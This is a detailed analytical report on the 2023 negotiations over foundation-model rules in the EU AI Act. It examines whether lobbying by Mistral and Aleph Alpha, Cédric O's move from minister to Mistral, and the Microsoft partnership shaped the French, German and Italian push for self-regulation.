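On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a non-paper, an unofficial document setting out their negotiating position. *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) is two pages long and names no company. It opens with support for the AI Act and a mild form of the sovereignty argument, that Europe needs rules under which "European players can emerge and carry our voice and values" in a global race.

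The governments wrote that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such", and that the risks lie in how AI is applied. They therefore wanted to separate models from general-purpose AI systems and were willing to let the law regulate the systems. France's own 2022 draft had not kept to this distinction, since it also covered pre-trained models.

For foundation models, the three governments opposed "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The codes would draw on principles the G7 had agreed that year and on the draft Act's article about voluntary codes. The only compulsory step would be for every developer to publish a model card for each foundation model. The non-paper leaves open whether a developer could decline to join a code.

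A model card is a document that describes a model's workings, capabilities and limits. The governments said it could include, for example, the number of parameters, the intended use, studies of bias and the results of red-teaming. They took these examples from what developers were already publishing, and they wanted the cards to follow developers' best practice. The industry would thus have largely written its own standard. A card also reports on tests without requiring any particular one, and the proposal did not provide for holding back a model that did badly.

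Under the proposal, an AI governance body "could" help write guidelines and check the model cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a model developer that broke the code of conduct. The authority should make suspected violations public, so bad publicity would have been the main penalty at first.

No sanctions would apply at first. They could be introduced later only after an observation period of unstated length, repeated breaches that were reported to the authority and left uncorrected, and an analysis and impact assessment. The clause mentions only breaches of transparency requirements, so a developer that honestly described an insecure model would not have met the conditions for sanctions.

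The governments rejected the two-tier approach in one sentence and gave no reason, which is puzzling because tiers would have put the heavy duties on American companies. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains that they feared customers would trust the smaller European providers less if only the big ones had to follow a code. A code that covered everyone but carried no sanctions would have given European firms the same credibility with little burden. Another possible reason is that the champions hoped to grow into the upper tier.

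| | French draft, May 2022 | Spanish proposal, October 2023 | Non-paper, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has binding duties | Providers of general-purpose AI that might serve high-risk uses | Providers of all foundation models, with more for the most capable and the most widely used systems | Developers of all foundation models, but only to publish a model card |
| Small firms | Exempt | Few would reach the upper tiers | No exemption |
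| Who checks the model | The provider itself | Outside experts vetted by the AI Office, for the upper tiers | The developer, which reports its results |
| Ultimate penalty for a model | Left to the Act's general rules | Suspension by the AI Office | No sanctions at first |

The non-paper does not ask for an exemption for small developers, the request that would have pointed most clearly to the champions. It also does not mention open-source models, although Mistral published many of its models openly and Spain, according to Mangin, had proposed to abolish the exemption for such models. This omission is only weak evidence that the text was not written to Mistral's order, because a government that wants no binding duties for anyone has little reason to argue about exemptions.

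In the non-paper, the governments promised to reduce "unnecessary administrative burdens on Companies that would hinder Europe's ability to innovate". TIME found the same phrase, down to the capital C, in the press release from the Rome meeting about three weeks earlier. The non-paper therefore grew at least partly out of talks between economy ministers, who are responsible for industry. Linking it to a firm in the same way would require a company document from before the Rome meeting that contains the phrase or the proposal.

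### From deadlock to the December deal

The Reuters report in Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023) expected the agreement between France, Germany and Italy to speed up the talks, but it slowed them down. An anonymous official in Parliament told Euractiv, "This is a declaration of war" (*France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models*, 2023). By 21 November, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) predicted that binding rules on foundation models would not get a qualified majority in the Council. The three states needed a fourth to block the law, and they may well have had one, since Mangin had counted "several" opponents.

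On Sunday 19 November, one day after the non-paper, the Commission presented a new compromise. It kept two tiers but removed much of the upper tier's content. Developers would document their models in model cards, and the extra commitments for the most powerful models would be set out in a non-binding code. The Commission also replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", the term used in the final law. Taylor Wessing noted that the text did not mention sanctions.

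TIME attributes the retreat to resistance from some member states. This is good evidence that governments changed the negotiating text, and it is stronger than any evidence in the documents that firms changed governments' positions. The non-paper itself may have mattered less than its fame suggests, because the Commission had already known of the objections for more than a week and would have had to work very quickly to write a compromise overnight.

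Spain was also softening its position. Its state secretary for digitalisation, Carme Artigas, said negotiators should be open to changing the foundation model rules as long as they preserved transparency, according to IAPP's *Countries offer conflicting resolutions on EU AI Act negotiations snag* (2023). On 21 November MEPs discussed the Commission's text with senior officials from the Commission and the Council. They reached no agreement, but two attendees told TIME they expected talks to centre on that text. The governments arranged to meet again on 23 November to look for a common position.

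Another technical meeting failed on Monday 27 November. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that the Spanish presidency would not go beyond codes of conduct. Parliament's negotiators accepted a code but wanted it on top of basic legal duties. They insisted on binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation and testing for models that posed systemic risks. Companies other than Mistral and Aleph Alpha also stood to gain from the deadlock, and on the same day six technology and industry associations, including BSA and CCIA, wrote to the negotiators to ask for "co-regulation".

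The next day Spain sent ambassadors a text that was stricter than its position of the 27th had suggested. It kept the three governments' terms but restored legal duties. Spain described the provisions as containing "only very limited obligations", according to the Council of the European Union's note of 28 November, but every provider would have a legal duty to evaluate and document its models. Providers of systemic-risk models would also have to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. Providers could now use the codes to show that they complied, and those that stayed out would have to prove it by other means. Spain also promised, in a footnote, to mention model cards in a recital, the explanatory part of a law.

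Spain also put a number on the upper tier. It proposed that the law should presume high-impact capabilities above 10^26 computing operations in training.

On the eve of the ambassadors' meeting of 1 December, France, Germany and Italy still did not support the Spanish approach, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, described the Council that day as divided. The ambassadors nevertheless gave Spain a revised mandate in two parts, on 29 November and 1 December. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) records the mandate but not whether or how individual governments came to support it.

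The last trilogue ran from 6 to 8 December. Negotiators had provisional terms for general-purpose AI by early Thursday 7 December, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*, and spent much of the remaining time on police use of AI. The deal contained binding duties, with codes as a way to meet them. Its threshold was 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the Council's mandate but higher than Parliament had first wanted. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) noted that open-source models were exempt from most of the duties.

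Belgium took over the Council presidency in January 2024 and sent the final text to ambassadors on the 26th. They approved it unanimously on 2 February. France was among the last to agree and did so with reservations, asking that the EU apply the law in a way that protected trade secrets and did not hold back competitive European models. By then the text was settled apart from lawyers' corrections, so France could only hope to influence how the EU would apply it. Ministers formally adopted the Act on 21 May.

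### What the timing can and cannot prove

France's position hardened between May 2022 and November 2023, even allowing for the first document being a presidency draft. Mistral was founded in that period, which would fit with the company having changed the government's mind. But in the same period ChatGPT appeared, Parliament proposed duties for every foundation model, and a global race to build such models began. These events gave French officials reasons to reconsider the question even if they had no interest in Mistral.

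The suddenness of the November objections is also weaker evidence of lobbying than it looks, because officials often object when they first see a proposal in legal language. Spain presented its first full legal draft on 5 November, and the governments attacked it four days later. Their views in September would be better evidence, but nobody had proposed tiers to them by then.

The political direction was already visible by the time of the walkout. The French president and the German chancellor had both warned in October against rules that would hold back European models, and the Rome meeting followed. A search for the firms' influence therefore has to focus on the summer and early autumn of 2023. A meeting or letter in mid-November could have affected the wording or tactics, but it would have come too late to explain the choice to oppose binding rules.

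Taylor Wessing writes that the three governments turned against binding rules "under pressure from national AI companies". It describes what Aleph Alpha and Mistral feared, but those fears show only that the companies had a motive to apply pressure. The IAPP is more careful and reports only that governments used Mistral as an argument.

Germany's position is also hard to interpret because several ministries shaped it. The economics and justice ministries shared responsibility for the AI Act, and the digital ministry under Volker Wissing was also active. Robert Habeck, the economics minister, was a Green, while Wissing and the justice minister, Marco Buschmann, belonged to the liberal FDP. Any disagreement among the ministries about foundation models was not between Habeck and Wissing, the two ministers who spoke most visibly. Habeck warned against over-regulation in October, and Digital Watch's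 *Tripartite Accord* reported that Wissing welcomed the joint paper. What the justice ministry wanted is less clear. The phrase from Rome suggests that economic policy guided the German position, but showing whether anyone in Berlin had to give way would require drafts from before and after the ministries consulted each other.

### Italy, which had no comparable champion

Taylor Wessing's phrase about pressure from national AI companies does not obviously apply to Italy, yet its government signed the same two pages.

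The evidence is mixed on whether Italy simply followed its larger partners. In mid-November the IAPP and Mangin still named only France and Germany. Even after the non-paper, the German mission in Brussels told TIME what "Germany and France" thought about regulating foundation models. The Italian mission did not reply in time for publication. But the three ministers had met in Rome in October, and the non-paper reused a phrase from their press release, which makes Italy look less like a late recruit.

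Italy may also have had its own reasons. Many Italian companies would buy models and few would build them, so the government might have thought that light rules for developers would bring cheaper models sooner. It could just as plausibly have wanted stricter rules, since buyers benefit when developers are legally required to tell them what they are buying. Italy was about to chair the G7 in 2024, and the non-paper based its codes of conduct on G7 principles. France, Germany and Italy are the only EU countries in the G7, and this may explain their joint paper better than their AI industries do.

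Whatever Italy's motive for signing, its signature shows that a government could oppose binding rules without a prominent champion of its own to protect. But France might not have opposed them without Mistral. Italy was joining a position that France and Germany had already begun to defend, and they might not have taken it if neither had had a company to protect.

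## Lobbying records: meetings, registers and released papers

The contacts that could have changed the French and German positions took place mostly between the spring and early autumn of 2023. Counts of meetings, lobbying registers and released papers cover part of that period. They are better evidence of who attended meetings than of what happened in them, and they are more complete for Germany than for France.

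Most of the counts come from groups that campaign against corporate lobbying. *EU-Lobbyreport 2024* (2024), by the German group LobbyControl, describes companies' lobbying as often a defensive fight against new rules. In France, the Observatoire des multinationales has reported a former minister and the retailer Shein to the country's transparency authority. Their campaigning is a reason to be careful with these groups' conclusions, but hardly a reason to dismiss a date or head count that a ministry could easily correct.

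### Aleph Alpha in Berlin

Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, who rank just below ministers. LobbyControl documented the contacts, and Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a Brussels campaign group, reported them. The company met Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Robert Habeck and Volker Wissing. In August its founder, Jonas Andrulis, also met the whole government at the cabinet's retreat in Meseberg.

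Two meetings a month is a lot for a start-up, but it is harder to judge whether it was disproportionate without matching counts for OpenAI, Bosch or consumer groups. The count also covers only meetings with each ministry's leadership. The official who drafts Germany's instructions for a working party in Brussels ranks well below a state secretary, and a short meeting with that official might have mattered more than a full day at Meseberg.

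Some of the interest came from the government. In April 2023, before the period LobbyControl counted, an internal memo in Habeck's economics ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" on AI because of the widespread media coverage. A ministry that wants publicity on AI will invite the country's best-known AI company whatever it thinks of the company's views on regulation. The two also had subjects besides regulation to discuss, since Aleph Alpha had just raised $500 million, according to *Byte by byte*, a November 2023 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory.

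Aleph Alpha's lobby papers, which LobbyControl obtained, are better evidence than the meetings because they contain a request. The company insisted that the law should regulate applications of AI models rather than the models themselves. The German government came to defend the same idea, and Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that it got the idea from the company. That is possible, but Corporate Europe Observatory gives no dates for the papers, so they may have reached Berlin after officials had formed their view.

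Other companies made the same argument as Aleph Alpha. In March 2023 Microsoft told the Commission to focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. OpenAI had argued the same just before it released ChatGPT. The November non-paper made this distinction in almost the same words as Microsoft. It was probably not copied from either company, since the Commission's 2021 draft already based its rules on the risk of applications.

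The official German register adds little about 2023. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), Aleph Alpha's current entry, shows that the company first registered on 17 August 2023, eleven weeks into the period that LobbyControl counted. For 2025 the company declared lobbying costs of €50,001 to €60,000 and the equivalent of half a full-time post. It declared no public grants above €10,000.

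The projects listed in the company's filing mostly concern how Germany should apply the AI Act. The Bundestag's *Einführung eines praxistauglichen Durchführungsgesetzes zum AI Act* (2024) dates the declaration on a German implementing law to 28 June 2024, a month after ministers adopted the Act. The filing is also careless in places. Under a heading about data protection law, the company repeated its description of its AI Act lobbying word for word.

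### Mistral in Brussels and Paris

Fewer of Mistral's 2023 meetings are on record. Just over two months after the company was founded, its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, to discuss generative AI. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels that summer, with Cédric O in charge of EU relations. The article shares whole sentences with Corporate Europe Observatory's account, so the two are not independent sources.

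The meeting with Viola does little to explain the French position, because Viola worked for the Commission, which later proposed the tiers that France opposed. Even so, few companies with about 20 employees get a meeting with a head of department.

The most striking French record concerns a dinner at the Élysée Palace, to which President Macron invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards on Twitter that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the top of the French state make an announcement based on it the next. Participants rarely claim influence so openly. However, Polu did not run Mistral, and he may have overestimated his own influence so soon after dining with the president. Corporate Europe Observatory thinks the dinner was highly effective in shaping France's position on the AI Act, but it does not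 identify the announcement, which could equally have been about research funding.

The French state also had a financial reason to care about Mistral. Bpifrance, the public investment bank, invested in the company's first funding round, in June 2023, and in its second, according to Electron Libre's *The BPI’s Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI*. The bank kept the amounts confidential. A government whose bank holds shares in a company may protect that company without being lobbied.

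Neither champion stands out in counts of meetings at the EU institutions. Corporate Europe Observatory found that senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, including ten with Google. Another 12 were with civil society, and one was with academics or research institutes.

That makes the business share 87%, whereas the group's later article gives 78% for corporate interests in the same year, still a large majority. The first count dates from November, so later meetings that year could have changed the share, but lowering it to 78% would have taken at least 11 more non-business meetings. The group more likely changed its categories.

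Members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI between January and 12 October 2023, 185 of them with business. Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce had the most. These are Corporate Europe Observatory's most dependable numbers because it published the data and its method. It counted a meeting if the title or the related file mentioned AI, so it would have missed a discussion of AI listed only as "digital policy". The counts also leave out requests that officials refused, so nobody can tell from them whether officials preferred business or business asked more often.

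These figures are mainly relevant to American lobbying, the leading rival explanation for what the governments did. Parliament's busiest month, with 67 meetings, was March 2023, the month before Mistral was founded.

### Cédric O's move from minister to lobbyist

Cédric O advised the president and the prime minister on the digital economy from May 2017 and was secretary of state for digital affairs, a junior minister, from March 2019 to May 2022. According to a biography at the Prairie Institute, a French AI research centre, he was a founding member of Macron's party and treasurer of the 2017 campaign. The biography calls him a "non-executive co-founder" of Mistral.

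O's role at Mistral was larger than that title suggests. At a hearing of a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence, the chair, Philippe Latombe, described him as a co-founder and shareholder from April 2023, through his consulting company Nopeunteo, and as Mistral's public affairs adviser until February 2024 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). O, who was under oath, did not dispute this. He was therefore Mistral's adviser throughout the dispute over foundation models and left the post in the month the governments approved the final text.

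French ministers who want to take private work within three years of leaving office need an opinion from the Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique (HATVP), the transparency authority. O asked for one in 2022, when he planned to set up a consulting company. In HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022), the authority approved the plan on several conditions:

| What O could not do | Until when |
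|---|---|
| Work for, advise or invest in a company that he had supervised, contracted with or helped decide about as a minister | Three years after he had done so |
| Work for or lobby the ministry for public accounts | 6 July 2023 |
| Work for or lobby the ministries for the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs | 20 May 2025 |
| Lobby ministers who had served alongside him, or former staff of his and some colleagues' offices who still held public posts | Three years after he last worked with each person |

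Corporate Europe Observatory writes that the authority forbade O to lobby his former colleagues in government, and wrongly adds that it forbade him to own shares in technology companies. The authority barred him only from companies he had dealt with as a minister, and Mistral was founded eleven months after he left office. It advised him to consult it before taking a client or a stake in the digital sector, but did not require him to.

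HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022* (2022) barred O from joining the board of Atos, a French IT company. The state had given Atos subsidies in 2021 for quantum computing, 5G and cloud services, and O's office had represented the economy ministry in the meetings about them. The test covers what a minister has already done for a company, so it did not stop O from co-founding one whose costs depended on a law still under negotiation.

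That left the conditions on O's lobbying, which also had gaps. He was free to lobby the Commission, the European Parliament and other countries' governments. In French law the president is not a member of the government, so the ban on approaching ministers did not clearly extend to Macron. The authority also restricted approaches that O made, but it is less clear what applied when the government approached him. By November 2023 he and Arthur Mensch sat with representatives of Google and Meta on an advisory committee on generative AI that the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, had set up.

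The economy ministry was plainly off limits to O until May 2025, and its minister represented France at the Rome meeting in October 2023. O would have broken his conditions by pressing that ministry about foundation models. If he respected them, Mistral's lobbyist could not have used the most obvious route to shape the French position, and any influence must have run through Mensch, the president's office or Brussels. Anyone who attributes France's change of position to O's old contacts needs to specify which of these explanations they mean.

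Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024) reported in June 2024 that the HATVP had confirmed opening a file on O. Three months later, the HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) approved his next venture, an education company, and kept limits on his lobbying until May 2025. The opinion does not mention Mistral or a breach of the earlier conditions, but it concerned a different company, so this omission does not clear him.

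In February 2026 Latombe brought up the case, without naming O, when the authority's president, Jean Maïa, came before a parliamentary committee for reappointment. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026), Maïa replied that the case raised the question of whether the authority could enforce its conditions, and that a new inspection plan should help. He announced no finding. He also said that the authority forbids fewer than 10% of moves and attaches conditions to 75%, so its control over former officials depends mostly on conditions it has trouble enforcing.

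Corporate Europe Observatory cites reports that O's Mistral shares earned him €23 million. This was probably their value on paper, since Mistral was a private company less than a year old.

O denies that he changed sides. At the 2026 hearing he said that his positions had not changed and that the rules he objected to had entered the talks only in September 2023. However, France had circulated its own draft duties for general-purpose AI a week before he left office. His answer does not resolve the conflict of interest, which concerns what he stood to gain and whom he could reach. But if it is true, it weakens the case that Mistral changed France's position, because the minister responsible for digital affairs would already have disliked such rules before the company existed.

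### The Microsoft partnership

Mistral and Microsoft announced a partnership in February 2024, before Parliament voted on the Act. Microsoft would invest €15 million, and Mistral would train and distribute its models on Microsoft's servers. The deal was awkward for Mistral, which had warned that the Act would make a "sovereign" European AI industry impossible. If French ministers did not know about the talks, they had weighed the sovereignty argument without a directly relevant fact.

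Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the talks had taken "some months of work". That could mean they began two months before February, in December 2023, when the negotiators struck their deal, or four months before, in October, when the three economy ministers met in Rome. The talks very probably overlapped with the end of the dispute, since France held out until 2 February, but they may not yet have begun when France turned against binding rules.

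When Microsoft and Mistral announced their partnership, Bertuzzi asked whether it was already being planned during the negotiations. He said many people involved in the AI Act had noticed that Microsoft, Google and other large companies lobbied less towards the end, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Green members of the European Parliament asked Commissioners Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft in breach of lobbying rules.

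A front for Microsoft would presumably have pushed for what Microsoft wanted. On 13 October 2023 Microsoft sent member states a paper, later obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, proposing that the Act should cover "only the most capable category of models". That would have put duties on Microsoft's partner OpenAI and probably spared Mistral. A month later France, Germany and Italy rejected tiers altogether. Their position was closer to that of Google, which had asked the negotiators to drop the tier for advanced models. Microsoft may still have welcomed the French resistance, but it could have let others argue against the rules without any agreement between them, and that would explain the lull in American lobbying just as well.

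The champions had other American ties besides Microsoft. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive and a long-standing opponent of EU regulation of AI, was a major investor in Mistral, and HP had invested in Aleph Alpha. A champion's lobbying may therefore serve foreign shareholders as well as the home industry, even if those shareholders give no instructions.

The official inquiries that followed concerned competition. The Commission said it would check the partnership against the EU's competition rules. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, heard representatives of both Microsoft and Mistral for its *Opinion 24-A-05 of 28 June 2024* (2024), which studied competition across generative AI. Such inquiries examine harm to rivals and customers, so they were unlikely to uncover who had directed Mistral's lobbying. The suspicion still rests on the timing and on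 what unnamed negotiators noticed.

### Later meetings and the papers released about them

Anyone can ask the EU institutions for their documents. An institution has 15 working days to answer and can extend this by another 15. AsktheEU, a website that publishes such requests and the replies, has several about Mistral.

Mistral met the Commission official Werner Stengg about the AI Act on 1 March 2024, twelve days before Parliament voted on it. Verheecke requested the papers from the meeting four days later and received some of them, including the minutes (*Meeting between Werner Stengg and Mistral AI on the AI Act*, 2024). National governments had approved the text a month before the meeting, so it can hardly have changed the law, but it is evidence that Mistral still had access as the Commission turned to applying it.

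Mistral met Commission members Stéphane Séjourné in March 2025 and Michael McGrath and Ekaterina Zaharieva in October. In November, Clément Pouré requested documents about these meetings. The three departments handling the request all extended the deadline into January 2026. They then released files that included minutes of the Zaharieva meeting and a briefing for McGrath.

The digital department was slower. Pouré (2025), in *Meeting between Emmanuelle Du Chalard and Mistral AI*, asked it about two meetings, in February and May 2025. The department extended its deadline to 7 January 2026 and missed it, and Pouré asked for a formal review two weeks later. The site's list of his requests, *Clément Pouré*, includes a reply about Mistral from May 2026. At that pace, documents about a meeting held during a negotiation may well arrive after the negotiation has ended.

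Mensch met the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, on 24 February 2026, and the Commission made the meeting public in a readout. Comte and Crofts reported that the two discussed how to compete with "hyperscalers", the very large cloud providers. The Commission was considering whether to bring some of their cloud businesses under the Digital Markets Act, its law on the market power of large technology companies. Microsoft is a hyperscaler, so Mistral was lobbying against its partner's interests here. This fits poorly with the idea of a lasting front, but it doesn't show whether one existed in 2023.

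### Budgets and the gaps in the registers

The digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Stieffatre, 2025). Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl drew these figures from the companies' own declarations in the EU's transparency register. Meta spent €10 million a year, and Microsoft and Apple €7 million each. Mistral was among the recent arrivals. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by the Dutch research group SOMO, puts the 2025 total for Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than €35 million.

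Meta's budget was thus at least 160 times what Aleph Alpha declared in Germany for 2025. The comparison is rough, because Meta's sum was for lobbying in Brussels and Aleph Alpha's was for lobbying in Berlin, and Aleph Alpha had by then given up on the largest models. Papers that the Swedish government released to Corporate Europe Observatory show the difference better. During the trilogues, Meta sent member states a 134-page table with columns for the positions of the Commission, Parliament and Council, and a fourth for Meta's preferred wording. A company of about 20 people could not have produced that table while also training models.

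Microsoft was well informed, too. Its paper of 13 October discussed a special category for the most capable models four days before the press reported the idea. Corporate Europe Observatory takes this as proof of inside knowledge. Microsoft probably did have inside knowledge, but the Commission had already brought up tiers at the trilogue early that month, so dozens of people could have passed the idea on.

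The champions therefore got so close to ministers because of their status, not their money. Aleph Alpha had 12 high-level meetings and Mistral had a dinner with the president because each was its country's best hope in AI, a position its government had helped to give it.

The reliability of spending figures and meeting lists depends on the disclosure rules. At EU level, only registered lobbyists may request meetings with commissioners, their staff or heads of department, which gives companies a strong reason to register. The French register is weaker. *Interest representation and lobbying in France*, by the law firm CMS, explains that lobbyists declare their spending in ranges, and that an organisation has to register only if someone in it spends more than half their time on lobbying over six months or contacts officials at least ten times in a year.

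A contact counts for the register only if the lobbyist started it, so a dinner at the president's invitation would not count. Enforcement is light. Despite several reminders, 330 lobbyists had filed nothing for 2024, and no court has convicted anyone for failing to declare since the register opened in 2017.

Lobbyists in France also report only once a year, so work done in January can take 14 months to appear. If Mistral lobbied French ministers in October 2023, its declaration would have been due around March 2024, weeks after France approved the Act.

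## Public statements and testimony about the 2023 dispute

Ministers and founders also argued about the AI Act in public. Unlike most lobbying records, their statements have exact dates and wording, so a reader can see who used an argument first.

### From O's call for regulation to Macron's criticism of the deal

In 2022, while he was still France's junior minister for digital affairs, Cédric O told a technology conference in New York that "we need more regulation", and he was prepared to accept different rules in Europe and the United States to get it. Corporate Europe Observatory considers his later views completely different. That slightly overstates the change, because a person can want strict rules for the uses of AI and none for the models.

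O did change his mind about diverging from the United States, though. By 19 May 2023, three weeks after Mistral's founding, he wanted the EU to pause its AI legislation and look for a common framework with Washington (O, 2023, *Bridging the AI Regulation Gap*). He called Parliament's version "a de facto ban" on developing large language models in Europe. The byline described him as a former secretary of state and did not mention Mistral. He was still milder than he later became. He took warnings of an "existential threat" seriously, and he complained about the speed and cost of the rules without claiming that models should be exempt from regulation altogether.

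In June, four entrepreneurs each asked President Macron one question on stage at VivaTech, a Paris trade show. Arthur Mensch of Mistral went first, and Macron's answer about AI lasted 16 minutes, according to French Tech Journal's *In The Spotlight* (2023). Mistral was then less than two months old. Kramer Levin's *France's take on artificial intelligence and on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that when someone at the show asked about the Act's rigidity, Macron replied that the priority was "to accelerate". Some technology executives had threatened to leave Europe over the law, but Thierry Breton, the French commissioner in charge of it, predicted that none would give up the biggest digital market.

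About 150 European companies then signed an open letter claiming that the Act "would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". According to Social Europe, O had initiated the letter with René Obermann, the chair of Airbus, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg of the venture capital fund La Famiglia. This makes Mistral's influence harder to isolate, because a French official who took the letter seriously may have been responding to Airbus rather than Mistral.

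On 4 October, the day after the trilogue at which the Commission suggested tiers, Mensch argued in Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) that responsibility for safety lay with the developers who build applications on top of models. He compared models to a programming language, which people can use to write malware as well as ordinary software.

The economy ministers of France, Germany and Italy met in Rome on 30 October with industry representatives whom their press release doesn't name. Corporate Europe Observatory thought that Robert Habeck, the German minister, sounded "like a tech spokesperson" when he called for innovation-friendly regulation of AI, "including general purpose AI". Those words alone could also mean that he wanted the law to cover general-purpose AI. But in the full release, posted by the Italian Embassy in Paris as *Italia, Germania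 e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull'intelligenza artificiale*, he went on to say that rules belonged where risks arise in application. That brought him closer to Mistral's argument that day than either of the other ministers, including his French colleague, Bruno Le Maire, who said in the release only that European legislation would mitigate the risks.

Le Maire was blunter at the press conference, where he put innovation and financing before regulation, according to Meta.mk's *Europeans to join forces to compete against US and China on AI*. Habeck warned there that Europe would "end up regulating a market that no longer exists", but he was objecting to slow decisions rather than strict rules.

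Three statements followed on successive days in mid-November. Mensch made his on the 16th, and Willison (2023), a programmer's blog, preserves it. Macron sent a video message to a start-up event on the 17th, as Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023) reported. The three governments circulated their non-paper on the 18th, and Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* quotes its key sentence. The table lists these statements alongside earlier versions of the argument, starting with the advice Microsoft gave the Commission that spring.

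| Date in 2023 | Speaker | Words |
|---|---|---|
| March | Microsoft | Focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology" |
| 4 October | Mensch | A model is "almost as a programming language" |
| 30 October | Habeck | Rules belong "where specific risks arise in application" |
| 16 November | Mensch | "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage" |
| 17 November | Macron | "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves" |
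| 18 November | France, Germany and Italy | Risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself" |

Mensch made the argument publicly nearly four weeks before Habeck did, as one would expect if the firm had persuaded the governments. But Microsoft had made it before Mistral existed, and anyone who believed in the Commission's 2021 draft could have reached it independently. A speechwriter can also borrow a line from a company to defend a policy the minister has already chosen.

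It would be stronger evidence of a firm's influence if a politician had repeated a point that only the firm was making. Mensch's statement of 16 November included such a point, a comparison with the C programming language, but it appears in neither Macron's reported words nor the non-paper. The champions were also not the only companies supporting the three governments. GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* (2023) reported that Apple, Google, Ericsson and SAP, an investor in Aleph Alpha, signed a letter backing them.

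Critics answered within days. On 28 November, Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023) called it "a gross mistake" to leave foundation models without mandatory rules. Fourteen AI specialists, including Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe, warned in Le Monde that giving up on ambitious rules would weaken Europe's historic position (*Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle*, 2023).

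Macron was still criticising the rules three days after negotiators reached a deal. On 11 December, he told an event in Toulouse that they were "not a good idea", according to Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework not a good idea, Macron says* (2023). He said Europe risked regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent", which is similar to what Habeck said in Rome. ANSA (2024) reported that Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, replied in the Financial Times that the Act would strengthen innovation and give companies legal certainty.

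### The case for regulating applications, and the replies

Mistral first claims that risk arises from how a model is used. In 2026, O gave the examples of a weather service that studies clouds, a laboratory that looks for drugs and a website that recommends cat videos. All three might use equally powerful models, so a model's power is a poor guide to the danger. Mensch pointed out that when criminals write malware in the C programming language, governments ban the malware and strengthen networks rather than regulate the language.

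He also addressed the fear that nobody would then make the models safe. According to TubeGraph, which publishes automated podcast summaries, he expected regulators to press application makers, who would in turn put "second order pressure" on the developers supplying them. If that works, the law can make models safer without regulating them directly.

The comparison with C is weak in one respect, because someone writing malware in C has to know how, whereas a capable enough model can do much of the writing. The product-safety approach that Mensch preferred also faces a legal difficulty. *A law for foundation models*, an article on the OECD's AI website, explains that this approach worked for years for toasters and toys, which have a narrow intended purpose. A foundation model has countless purposes, many of which its developer may not have foreseen. *Protect the EU AI Act*, by the Future of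 Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, adds that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models, which makes the models products in their own right.

Second-order pressure also requires customers who can tell whether a model is safe and get it fixed if it isn't. A business that rents a model can test its answers and filter some of them out, but only the developer can retrain it to remove a fault. Mistral's open models are a partial exception because customers can retrain their own copies, but fixing one copy doesn't fix the others.

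The next premise is that fixed compliance costs burden small developers most. Mensch said in 2026 that Mistral had five people working on compliance with all the laws that apply to it. That is 0.5% of its 1,000 employees today, but it would have been almost a quarter of the 22 it had during the dispute, leaving fewer people to train models.

Judging the compliance burden by staff numbers exaggerates it, however, because a company with few staff can still spend heavily on training. In an article of 13 December, Verfassungsblog (2023) estimated that compliance would cost roughly 1% of total development costs for models below the level of GPT-4, which it considered affordable for Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Mistral raised €105 million in its first funding round. If it had spent all of that on development, compliance would have cost about €1 million, a significant expense for a start-up but not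 a prohibitive one.

If the law spares the developer, some of the compliance work moves to its customers. In the earlier Verfassungsblog article, Jascha Bareis objected that the three governments' plan would shift the costs of compliance and liability to thousands of smaller companies and public agencies. In *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future*, the Centre for Future Generations likewise expected rules for applications to fall mainly on everyday uses and smaller businesses, while a handful of large companies regulated themselves.

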